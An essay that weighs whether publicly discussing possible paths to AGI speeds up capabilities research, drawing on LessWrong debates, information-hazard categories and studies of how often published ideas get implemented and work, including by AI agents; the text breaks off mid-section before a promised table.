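# Does publicly discussing how AGI might be built speed up or slow down AI capabilities research?

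## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, and so brings AGI closer. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of them would like AGI to come later because they doubt that their work will be ready in time. Some avoid saying publicly how they think someone could build AGI, because they fear that a correct idea would reach people able to use it. Others in the field reply that a broad idea does not speed up capabilities research until someone turns it into a working system, and that alignment researchers need to debate publicly what they are trying to align.

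Much of this argument has taken place in comment threads, including one from 2019 and one from 2021 that were prompted by posts by the researcher Jessica Taylor.

### Taylor's complaint and the replies to it

Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does alignment research. In 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on the forum LessWrong (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran events in the same social circle). She wrote that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about this among rationalists, as the LessWrong community calls itself, would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous. She linked to similar forecasting work that she published later so that readers could judge the danger for themselves.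 She also recalled that people around her tried hard to persuade her that AGI was near and that her talking openly about AI put the world at risk, even when she spoke only in general terms and described no new algorithm.

This is Taylor's account, and other people disputed parts of it. In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards*, she answered critics of the first one, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who said she had left out what caused the mental-health problems she described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the omission was large enough to mislead readers. He also disputed her memory that he and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, had told her that the AI company DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons to. Yudkowsky had no memory of saying this and thought it unlike him. When Taylor described the occasion, a research retreat,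 he accepted that such a discussion could have happened, but said it would have been a very different event from the one her post suggested. Neither objection concerns the blog post on timelines, but both are reasons to treat that episode as one participant's recollection.

The comments are better evidence that people held the view she described, because some commenters said they did. One reader quoted her sentence about the blog post and asked whether anyone believed the claim or wanted to defend it. That reader's intuition was that discussing AI timelines (estimates of when AGI will be built) inside these communities almost certainly had a negligible effect on when AGI would be built, and a much larger potential benefit for alignment research.

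One commenter "kind of" believed that public discussion speeds up capabilities research. The commenter thought that talk of short timelines had already had some influence on research into scaling up AI models, and that the community was close enough to the leading laboratories for its ideas to reach them. Someone objected that this might have been a fair worry in 2017 but that by 2021 it was too late to prevent the effect. The commenter thought the same mechanism could still operate, though with less harm, and another participant remarked that even if one such effect had already occurred, there could be others. The commenter still thought the benefits of public discussion were probably greater than the harm, but said it would not be crazy to conclude the opposite.

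A second defender recalled thinking, in about 2014, that a song plotted by its frequencies is basically an image, so existing image techniques such as style transfer (redrawing one picture in the manner of another) could be applied to music. The first paper the commenter knew of that did something similar appeared in 2018. The commenter thought a post in 2014 might have brought it forward, but perhaps the idea was bad, or perhaps nobody would have acted on it just from reading it. Music was also an unusual case, since the companies with large song libraries wanted to stay on good terms with producers and had little reason to do such research. The example shows that four years can pass between an idea and its publication, but we can tell little from the gap alone about what an earlier post would have done. This commenter, too, was much less certain that people ought to keep quiet.

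Another participant thought the question combined two statements, "timelines are short" and "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such." The first seemed harmless in a LessWrong post, though a famous AI researcher or politician might help start a race by announcing in a prominent newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today. The second could be a problem if the path is an obscure line of research, or if it is well known but not widely accepted and the post adds new evidence or good new arguments for it. The participant also saw how worry about the second statement could discourage people from making the first, since someone who cannot safely explain an estimate may prefer not to mention it.

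A rather strong reply to this was that an explanation could speed things up only if the person giving it knew the path to AGI quite precisely, which is not very plausible. The exception would be if AGI were so near that other people were about to stumble onto the same path, but then the explanation would change little.

### The argument from X and Y

The 2019 thread contains the most explicit argument for silence. Taylor had written an essay claiming that social and financial pressures push people towards predicting AGI too soon. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that sharing them would help others build AGI faster. A colleague called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor mostly examined the credibility of the people making predictions, not their technical claims. One reason was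 that a well-reputed person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed AI up. Her 2021 complaint therefore repeated an earlier one, and she is the source for both.

A commenter who worked at MIRI and helped to run LessWrong, and who stressed that the views were personal, objected to the essay. The commenter started from nuclear weapons. Whether such a weapon was possible was once an open technical question, and some scientists had private information about it, including intuitions from their own laboratory work. Debating the question in public would have had costs, and secrecy was sensible. The case of AI, on this view, runs as follows:

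- A researcher expects AGI soon because technology X and technology Y, which already exist separately, would fit together neatly.
- To justify the estimate in public, the researcher has to name X and Y.
- A reader who had not thought of joining them now tries it.
- If the combination works, AGI arrives earlier than it would have, and the estimate has helped to make itself true.

The argument also assumes, as the commenter stated, that one more scientist working on a problem speeds up progress on it. The commenter acknowledged that a researcher who tells no one about an idea for combining X and Y will never hear if somebody has already tried it and failed. Private discussion would bring out some of these facts, and the commenter did not find it obvious that public discussion would do much better.

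A second commenter accepted that arguments of the X-and-Y form have a downside and asked how much of a forecast a researcher really has to hide. The researcher could publish a probability distribution over dates and say that, for example, 60% of the reasoning behind it rests on technical views that will stay private. The researcher could publish the other 40%, which would rest on base rates (such as how often comparable predictions have come true). Readers might still come to understand the field better and use that understanding for capabilities research. The commenter weighed this risk against several ways silence harms alignment research, and drew a historical parallel. Two decades earlier, people could have hidden the idea that an AI system might improve itself and quickly become far more capable, for fear of inspiring someone to build one. The commenter thought that publishing it had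 clearly been right.

This commenter also argued, and the one from MIRI mostly agreed, that any particular theory alignment researchers have about how AI will reach human level is probably wrong, because the question is very hard and they have no compelling advantage at it over thoughtful machine-learning researchers. Publishing a wrong theory reveals little of use. The more likely a researcher is to be wrong, the less harm disclosure does and the more outside criticism helps. Silence therefore makes most sense for researchers with good grounds for confidence, but those grounds are hard to get without first letting other people criticize the idea.

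### Technical details and strategy

Taylor replied that there are often good reasons to keep specific technical details of a dangerous technology secret, but that keeping strategy secret is unwise. By "public" she meant the people who would take an intellectual interest in the ideas, and she was not proposing a mass campaign. She argued that anyone who withholds strategic thinking must believe either that this public should have worse beliefs about AI strategy than it could have, or that its present beliefs are already exactly as good as they should be. Someone who wants the public to have worse beliefs, and offers no good argument for it, gives the public reason to suspect them of acting against its interest. She added that bad strategic beliefs lead people to do foolish things, and that people frighten one another when they hide their plans. She allowed that good public arguments might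 one day favour closing some strategic topics, but thought they did not in 2019.

Two objections followed. One commenter imagined a researcher, Alice, who has specific reasons to think a topic is dangerous, but nobody can understand those reasons without understanding the topic. She can't share the information or her reasons for withholding it, so a rule that treats her silence as suspicious punishes her for what she knows. Taylor answered that Alice can argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or show the material to Carol, whom both Alice and her critic Bob trust. Carol can then tell Bob how dangerous it is. If Alice refuses to do any of this, Taylor thought she might still be right, but that this was unlikely enough for the loss of reputation to be fair.

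The other objection, from the commenter who worked at MIRI, was that people can infer details from a strategy. The commenter's example was the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money, though in the commenter's account it obviously was not. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational, inferred that the Shuttle had a secret use, and built a copy to be ready. There was no secret use, but the commenter suggested that if there had been one, the Soviets might have found it just by asking what the Americans knew that they did not.

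Strategic and technical information about AGI are hard to separate, because a development path (a broad account of how someone could build AGI, such as scaled-up deep learning) is both. Alignment researchers need it to know which kind of system to prepare for, but a laboratory can also use it to decide which technical research to fund.

### Three paths and the levels of detail

Three development paths serve as examples throughout, and they differ in how much a sentence recommending them gives away.

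*Deep learning* trains artificial neural networks with many layers. A network is a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. People who see deep learning as a path to AGI usually also accept the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks, trained with more data and computation, will keep gaining general abilities.

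A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of probabilities. Each node stands for a variable, such as "it rained" or "the grass is wet", and an arrow from one node to another marks a direct dependence. Every node carries the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents), and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of these:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

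When one variable becomes known, the program recalculates the rest. An AGI built this way would reason over an explicit model of the world that people could, in principle, inspect.

*Whole brain emulation* would copy an existing intelligence. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, model how each part behaves, and run the model on a computer. They could do this without a theory of intelligence, but they would need scanning methods, accurate models of neurons and a great deal of computing power, none of which a blog post recommending the approach would provide.

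A writer can discuss any of these at very different levels of detail, as the idea about music from the 2021 thread illustrates.

| Level of detail | What a reader learns | In the music example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare estimate | A date or a range of probabilities | Software will restyle songs within five years |
| Estimate with outlined grounds | How much rests on technical views, how much on past trends | The same, "mostly for technical reasons" |
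| Named approach | "Approach A may work" | Image methods may work on music |
| Argued combination | Why A should work, or which parts fit together | A song plotted by frequency is in effect an image, so style transfer should carry over |
| Published method | Design, training procedure, results | A paper on a network that does it |
| Released system | Code, settings, data, perhaps trained weights | Files that others can run |

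From here on, a "high-level idea" means a named approach or an argued combination. It identifies an approach that might work but doesn't include the code, settings or data needed to carry it out. The X-and-Y argument is about argued combinations. Taylor's unwritten blog post would have contained an estimate, and the people who discouraged her from writing it worried that it would start a conversation in which others might supply the rest.

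### Kinds of information hazard

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified these hazards in 2011, and three of his types are relevant here. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a bomb. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be released code and weights. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to an already known idea or fact leads more people to act on it.

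Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, compiled summaries of writing on information hazards, much of it about biological risks. The summaries contain a similar distinction between conceptual ideas and implementation details, and another between bad actors and careless ones. With AGI, the fear is largely about careless actors, since a company can adopt an idea with good intentions and still move faster than alignment research.

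A LessWrong writer described a possible idea hazard while preparing an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The essay would explain why more ambitious tasks require more "agentic" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals through many steps on their own. If the explanation was convincing, some developers might try to make their systems more agentic sooner. The writer leaned towards explaining it plainly, partly because plenty of people in the AI business could work it out themselves.

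The summaries that Nonlinear collected illustrate attention hazards with the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible before cases came all at once when the idea received publicity. The example weakens the argument that an idea already in print can do no further harm, as does a warning in the same collection that people overestimate how widely their own knowledge is shared. But the collection also includes the opposite consideration, that one more mention of something already discussed everywhere adds little danger. The participant in the 2021 thread who saw no harm in another post endorsing a famous approach was relying on this consideration.

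### The claim as a conditional

Put together, the worry about publishing a development path comes to a conditional claim. Talk speeds up capabilities research only if someone able to act on it reads it, implements the idea, succeeds, and would not have got there as soon anyway. As a rough formula,

$$\text{expected speed-up} = p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{implement}} \times p_{\text{succeed}} \times T$$

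where each probability assumes that the step before it has happened, and $T$ is the counterfactual speed-up: how much earlier the result comes, on average, than it would have come without the publication. Because the terms multiply, a single one near zero makes the whole product small, however large the others are.

The people in the two threads disagreed about different terms in the formula. The commenter who stressed how close the community was to the leading laboratories was arguing that $p_{\text{read}}$ is not small. Doubts about whether alignment researchers can predict the path to AGI concern $p_{\text{succeed}}$, and the remark that others would soon find the path anyway concerns $T$. The formula has to be read more loosely to cover an attention hazard, because the reader may have known the idea for years and discussion changes the effort or money put into it. A positive result would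 not settle whether to publish, because the formula leaves out the benefits of open discussion for alignment research. Both commenters who defended the mechanism in 2021 thought the speed-up was or might be real, but neither concluded that Taylor should have kept her estimate to herself.

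## What it takes to turn a published idea into a working system

It is true almost by definition that an idea speeds nothing up until someone implements it. This is reassuring only if implementation is hard enough to stop most ideas, or to hold them up for a long time. There are roughly six steps between a published idea and a working system, and ideas drop out at all of them:

1. A team able to act on the idea comes across it. Thousands of papers and posts compete for the team's time.
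2. The team ranks it above its own ideas, usually before anybody has evidence that it works.
3. Someone writes the code and makes the many decisions that the idea left open.
4. The team gives it computing power that another experiment could have used.
5. The idea improves a small system. Most don't, even when the code is correct.
6. The improvement holds up in a large system. Some gains shrink as the network grows, and some changes make training break down.

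Each of the available studies covers one or two of these steps. Nearly all of them concern research papers or written proposals, which give a reader much more detail than a high-level idea does, so high-level ideas would probably fail more often than these studies suggest.

### Deciding which ideas to try

Publishing an idea is not enough to get it adopted. The Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017. Researchers proposed many changes to it over the next three years, but Narang, Chung and colleagues observed in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) that the most widely used systems adopted few of them. These were changes to the most popular design in the field, so lack of publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

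Part of the difficulty is that people are bad at judging an idea from its description. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, chosen at random within topics they knew. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had generated the other 24. All concerned new ways of prompting language models, and each was meant to be feasible within three months. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had scored the same ideas from their written descriptions in an earlier study.

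The AI-generated ideas scored higher overall than the human ones before anyone tried them (5.38 against 4.60 out of 10), but lower afterwards (3.41 against 3.97). With so few projects, the final difference could be chance, but the scores of the AI-generated ideas clearly fell further. Their effectiveness score dropped from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas barely changed.

More important for the argument about disclosure, scores for the written ideas were a poor guide to scores for the finished projects. The correlation was weak on most measures and moderately negative for excitement about the AI-generated ideas, so those that had sounded most exciting tended to get lower excitement scores once they were carried out. Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with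 older methods and high running costs.

Si and colleagues dropped one idea from their study because it was so vague that the researcher had to invent the details of the method. Many high-level ideas would have the same problem. A team that reads a public argument for an approach can't easily tell whether it deserves a hundred hours of skilled work that would otherwise go to the team's own projects. However, the study covers a narrow and unusually cheap kind of research, and someone choosing among ideas for training large models might have better or worse judgment.

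### Writing the code, with more and less help

The most direct test of how much the level of detail matters comes from a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes in 21 successive records. The code behind each record is public.

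Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into tasks for AI agents, meaning language models that write code, run it and revise it in a loop. An agent received the code of one record and had to match the speed of the next. It worked without help or with some combination of three hints:

- a description of the change in ordinary prose
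- a "mini-paper" that summarised the change in the style of a research article
- pseudocode, which sets out the steps of a program in something close to code

The researchers scored each attempt by the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time of the record the agent started from, $t_{\text{new}}$ is the training time of the next human record, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the training time of the agent's version. If the old record took 10 minutes, the new one took 8 and the agent's version took 9, the agent recovered 50% of the improvement. The full experiment had 6,840 runs of up to 20 hours each, using four language models and five ways of organising an agent's attempts, with three repetitions of each setup.

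Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the averages with hints as a range across the five ways of organising the attempts.

| Model | Prose | Mini-paper | Pseudocode | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16–26% | 12–25% | 40–43% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6–10% | 9–20% | 7–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9–19% | 15–24% | 13–23% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3–14% | 6–34% | 5–18% | 10–31% |

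For o3-mini, the strongest of the four models on most hints, pseudocode helped about twice as much as prose, and prose barely helped, as someone who thinks high-level ideas are harmless would expect. But Gemini did about equally well with every kind of hint. Extra detail also only helps an implementer who is good enough to use it. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and produced broken code, whereas an agent without a hint often left the program almost as it was.

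More background reading did not help either. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software module so new that two of the models may not have seen it in training. The researchers gave those two a blog post explaining it, with usage examples, but the share recovered fell slightly, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for DeepSeek-R1.

The agents also had trouble building one improvement on top of another. In a separate experiment, o3-mini got all three hints but had to start each task from its own previous solution instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up but only about 20% of the second, compared with about 60% of the second when it started from the human code. It recovered none of the third. An outsider who tries to catch up with a laboratory by reading about its methods has a similar problem, since small errors in the early steps spoil the later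 ones.

The agents had more help than the reader of a blog post would. They started from working code, each test took minutes, and even the prose hint described the exact change. A remark like "a better training algorithm should help" is much less specific. The agents still recovered less than half of the speed-up on average. However, they used models from early 2025. Some of those models may also have seen the public records during training, which would make the scores too high.

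Human engineers find this kind of work hard too. In PaperBench, people or agents try to replicate papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. Even with published methods to work from, human experts scored 41% and the best agent 27%, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

### From working code to a working improvement

Implementing a published idea correctly often brings no gain. To find out why so few changes to the Transformer had caught on, Narang and colleagues rebuilt dozens of them in a single codebase. They trained each version at about 223 million parameters, holding either the size of the network or the amount of calculation roughly constant. They compared each with the standard design at predicting unseen text, on three language tasks, and on English-to-German translation.

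Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped usually were minor adjustments, made the network bigger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase that the study used. To check whether mistakes in their code explained these results, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct.

Ideas from the same codebase did better, which suggests that a paper leaves out something its inventors know or have built into their software. The researchers guessed that performance depends heavily on implementation details. They had also deliberately kept the training settings the same for every version, which puts an idea that needs its own tuning at a disadvantage. So we can't tell how many of the failed ideas were worthless and how many would have worked after another month of adjustment. Either way,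 a team that read the paper and gave the idea one fair try would have dropped it.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger networks in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters (their stated total of 20 includes the unmodified network). On a set of 12 benchmarks, six changes scored nominally better than the baseline, six scored worse, and the rest fell within the random variation between runs. Two improvements remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. When they moved to networks of 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two changes broke down in all three attempts. The remaining change, a small adjustment to how the network distributes its attention over the words in a text, had raised the average benchmark score at the smaller size by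 about 0.9 percentage points.

This team did not tune the settings for each idea either, and picked ideas to cover different parts of the network, so one success in 19 is not an estimate of the success rate for published ideas in general. But unlike high-level ideas, every idea in the set came with public code or a description detailed enough to reproduce it, and had at least one published test on a network of half a billion parameters or more.

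The tests also needed much more compute as the models grew. A run at 1.2 billion parameters took eight chips about 16 hours, or about 130 chip-hours. A run at 3 billion parameters took 16 chips about three days, or roughly 1,150 chip-hours. The largest models that companies train are far bigger than either.

### The few ideas that matter a great deal

The evidence so far favours the view that publication is mostly harmless, because the typical idea does little even when implemented well. But the history of language models shows why it may be a mistake to judge by the typical idea.

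By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations account for this. They measured each innovation by how much it reduces the computation needed for the same result. If the old method uses computation $C$ and the new one reaches the same quality with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the computation.

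For most innovations, the gain $f(C)$ was small and roughly constant. Most gains stayed below 1.5, though a few approached or exceeded 2. The gains also overlapped, so when the researchers combined the innovations they had tested, the total gain was 7.9 rather than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

The exceptions were two innovations whose gains grow with the amount of computation. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that processes text strictly in sequence, to the Transformer. The other is a correction to a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger network and more text. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the Transformer was worth a factor of 352, the correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Since gains multiply, the researchers worked out each share from logarithms:

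$$\frac{\ln 352+\ln 3.7}{\ln 3360}\approx 0.88$$

Two innovations therefore account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That figure is approximate, because their largest network had 29 million parameters and the factor of 352 assumes that the trend continues over several further orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the assumed trend by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still made up most of the total. The total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data or many small improvements they did not test could explain some of that gap. They also left out most developments since 2023, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

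I think the expected harm of publishing ideas comes almost entirely from a small number of them, which an average over typical ideas hides. The correction to how training budgets should be divided is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that publishing ideas does little harm, because it fits into a sentence. Researchers recommended in 2020 that most of a larger budget should go into a bigger network. Others concluded in 2022 that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. A company already training large models could follow the new advice by changing a couple of numbers in its plan.

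However, the sentence was worth believing only because of the measurements behind it. The earlier rule was just as short and came from capable researchers, but it was wrong, partly because their experiments were too small. A forum post suggesting, without measurements, that companies were using too little text would have been right, but readers would have had no good way to tell it from many wrong suggestions.

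Important ideas can also look ordinary at first. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small networks worse but large ones better. A team that tests outside ideas only on small networks would discard such a method. Someone deciding whether to publish faces the same uncertainty, and will rarely know whether their idea belongs to the harmless majority.

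### AI agents as implementers

When the commenters on Taylor's posts argued about this in 2019 and 2021, implementing an idea took a skilled engineer weeks. In AI companies this is changing fast. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its models did the rating for the second. The share of merged code also doesn't measure the labour saved, since people may still spend a lot of time deciding what the code should do and checking it.

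Outside evidence supports the narrower claim that agents can carry out standard procedures. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to improve existing language models by post-training, the training that follows initial training on large amounts of text. Over 1,338 attempts, they ran the whole process themselves and improved on the starting model on all seven benchmarks. In one run on school mathematics, an agent raised the score from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours. The paper concludes that execution leaves little room for improvement and that the main constraint lies elsewhere.

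The speedrun gives some idea of how much has changed since the experiment with hints. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 trials with 18 models on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access. They had the starting code and the information that a better method existed, but no description of it. The starting code took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, which closed 82% of that gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

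Agents without hints had recovered at most 20% in the 2025 experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer agents had much more time and computing power, worked on a different set of improvements, and may have seen more of the solutions in training. The company also continued only its most promising runs and warns that the results vary a lot by chance. Even so, the best models now seem to need far less help than a prose description provides.

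None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled techniques already in the research literature, and nearly all the models found similar ones. The models differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker agents gave up on an idea after a single test or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique to its own programming errors. Stronger agents repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. If published techniques are already in a model's training data, then anyone who runs a good agent also gets some knowledge of the literature with it, and the first step in the list becomes much easier. The agent would not necessarily pick out one forum post, but obscurity protects an idea less than it did.

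Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for chips, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for a conference. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

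These reviewers may have been biased, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Two papers is also a tiny sample. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in much the same ways.

The agents had good ideas and could write the code, but they judged the evidence badly. They proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A published argument for one of those directions would have given them little new information, although it might have persuaded the people in charge to make the agents persist. As long as researchers have to judge the evidence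 themselves, their time limits how many ideas they can test properly.

Results from other sciences are similar. *NatureBench* (2026) has 90 tasks drawn from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The best of 12 agent set-ups clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of them, mostly by turning the problem into a familiar kind of prediction task. Agents failed mostly because they chose the wrong method or had too little computing power, and seldom because they misunderstood the task. Agents do better at reproducing known results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports much higher success rates for recent coding agents than earlier studies found, but those agents had the original replication materials, which makes the task much easier than starting from an idea.

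### Why cheap implementation matters, and what computing power still limits

Reducing the labour needed to implement ideas speeds up projects that a team would have started anyway, and it also changes which ideas get tried. Suppose a laboratory has the staff to try ten outside ideas a year, and an idea from a blog post would rank fiftieth on its list. The laboratory never tries it, so publishing it did no harm. If AI agents cut the labour per trial to a tenth, the laboratory can try a hundred ideas, including this one. The old reassurance that such ideas would go untried depended on laboratories having more ideas than their staff could test, and agents let them test more. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, had agents run 700 experiments in two days, as Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*.

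All of these trials need chips, however. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and used about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline, a 2% improvement on a very small model. *Aster* (2026) lists three other AI contributions to the speedrun, which each cut the training time by 0.9% to 1.6%. When labour becomes nearly free, a laboratory can run enough of these trials to occupy all its chips, and then it can test a new idea only by dropping another one.

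Large systems make the limit much tighter, since even a rich company can afford few full-size training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out two simple ways to think about this. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, $A$, by the computing power used for training, $T$:

$$C=A\cdot T$$

Capability $C$ then rises with every improvement in the algorithms, however little computing power there is. The paper argues that this is wrong because past progress mostly favoured large-scale training. At the opposite extreme, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough computing power to make use of them:

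$$C=\min(A,T)$$

In that case, more good ideas don't help once $A$ has caught up with $T$. Reality is presumably somewhere between the two models. The closer it is to the second, the less a published idea can speed up progress before the next generation of data centres is ready.

The barrier at the final step is real for ideas whose benefits appear only at great size, but other ideas can get past it on a modest budget. Many useful ideas are cheap to test. New prompting methods and ways of organising agents need no training, and post-training a small model can take hours. Small experiments can also produce methods that work at scale. Participants in the speedrun invented the Muon training algorithm on a model with 124 million parameters, and the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger language model, later used it.

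The other reason is that good advice is more valuable when computing power is scarce. A laboratory that can test a thousand ideas on small models but only a few on large ones has to choose which ideas get the large runs, and small tests can be misleading about the ideas that matter most. A convincing public argument that some approach improves with scale could then persuade the laboratory to choose it, even if everyone had known about the approach for years. I suspect this is now the most plausible way for a high-level idea to speed up capabilities research. But the laboratory would have to trust the argument over its own measurements, and it has good reason not to, because experts have a poor record of judging untested ideas.

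The protection that limited computing power provides is also very uneven. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets gain much more from new algorithms than small ones do. Someone with a capable agent and a few chips can now implement many published ideas but can't find out which would work at scale. The largest laboratories have both the agents and the chips to do this, so they are slowed the least, and they are the readers who most worry alignment researchers.

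## Whether the idea would have been found anyway

The laboratories that can implement an outside idea fastest also employ many people who think about the same problems all day, so they may well have the idea without help. That is why the formula for the expected speed-up ends in $T$, the counterfactual speed-up. It is the difference between two dates:

$$T=t_{\text{silence}}-t_{\text{publication}}$$

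Here $t_{\text{publication}}$ is the date of the result if someone publishes the idea, and $t_{\text{silence}}$ is the date if nobody does. Suppose a post in January 2027 gives a company an idea that takes a year to implement. If the company's own staff would have had the idea in July 2027, the post brings the result forward by six months. If nobody would have had it until 2037, the post brings it forward by ten years. But if the result also needs a data centre that opens in 2040, the post doesn't change the date, because the company must wait for the chips either way.

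A small $T$ can still matter. A commenter on *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 LessWrong post about discoveries that nobody else was close to making, imagined a field in which important discoveries have to come in sequence, one a year. Someone who makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 then brings the later ones forward too. This holds only while a lack of ideas is what limits progress. If a shortage of chips or money limits it later, the head start shrinks or disappears.

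Once an idea is public, nobody can observe when it would have been found without that disclosure, so people on both sides argue from the history of science.

### How often people find the same thing independently

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Familiar examples of these "multiples" are calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at almost the same time. The sociologist Robert K. Merton later worked with 264 cases. In 1961 he argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his more relevant examples for a debate about keeping ideas private.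 Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

Merton himself saw the weak point in this evidence. In Merton (1963), *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he noted that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many people have to work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it within a given time. He warned that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Similarly, other scientists did eventually repeat Cavendish's discoveries, but some of them took decades.

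Lists of famous cases also can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers went looking for them. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to measure the rate systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared databank before they publish, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could count how often separate teams had been working on the same protein. They found this for 2.9% of proteins. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patent applications.

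Clancy used these rates to estimate roughly how long it would take someone else to publish an abandoned idea. If the chance that another person publishes it is $h$ each year, the chance that nobody has published it after $n$ years is $(1-h)^n$. The table shows this chance for his figures and for a made-up rate of 50%, which represents a very crowded field.

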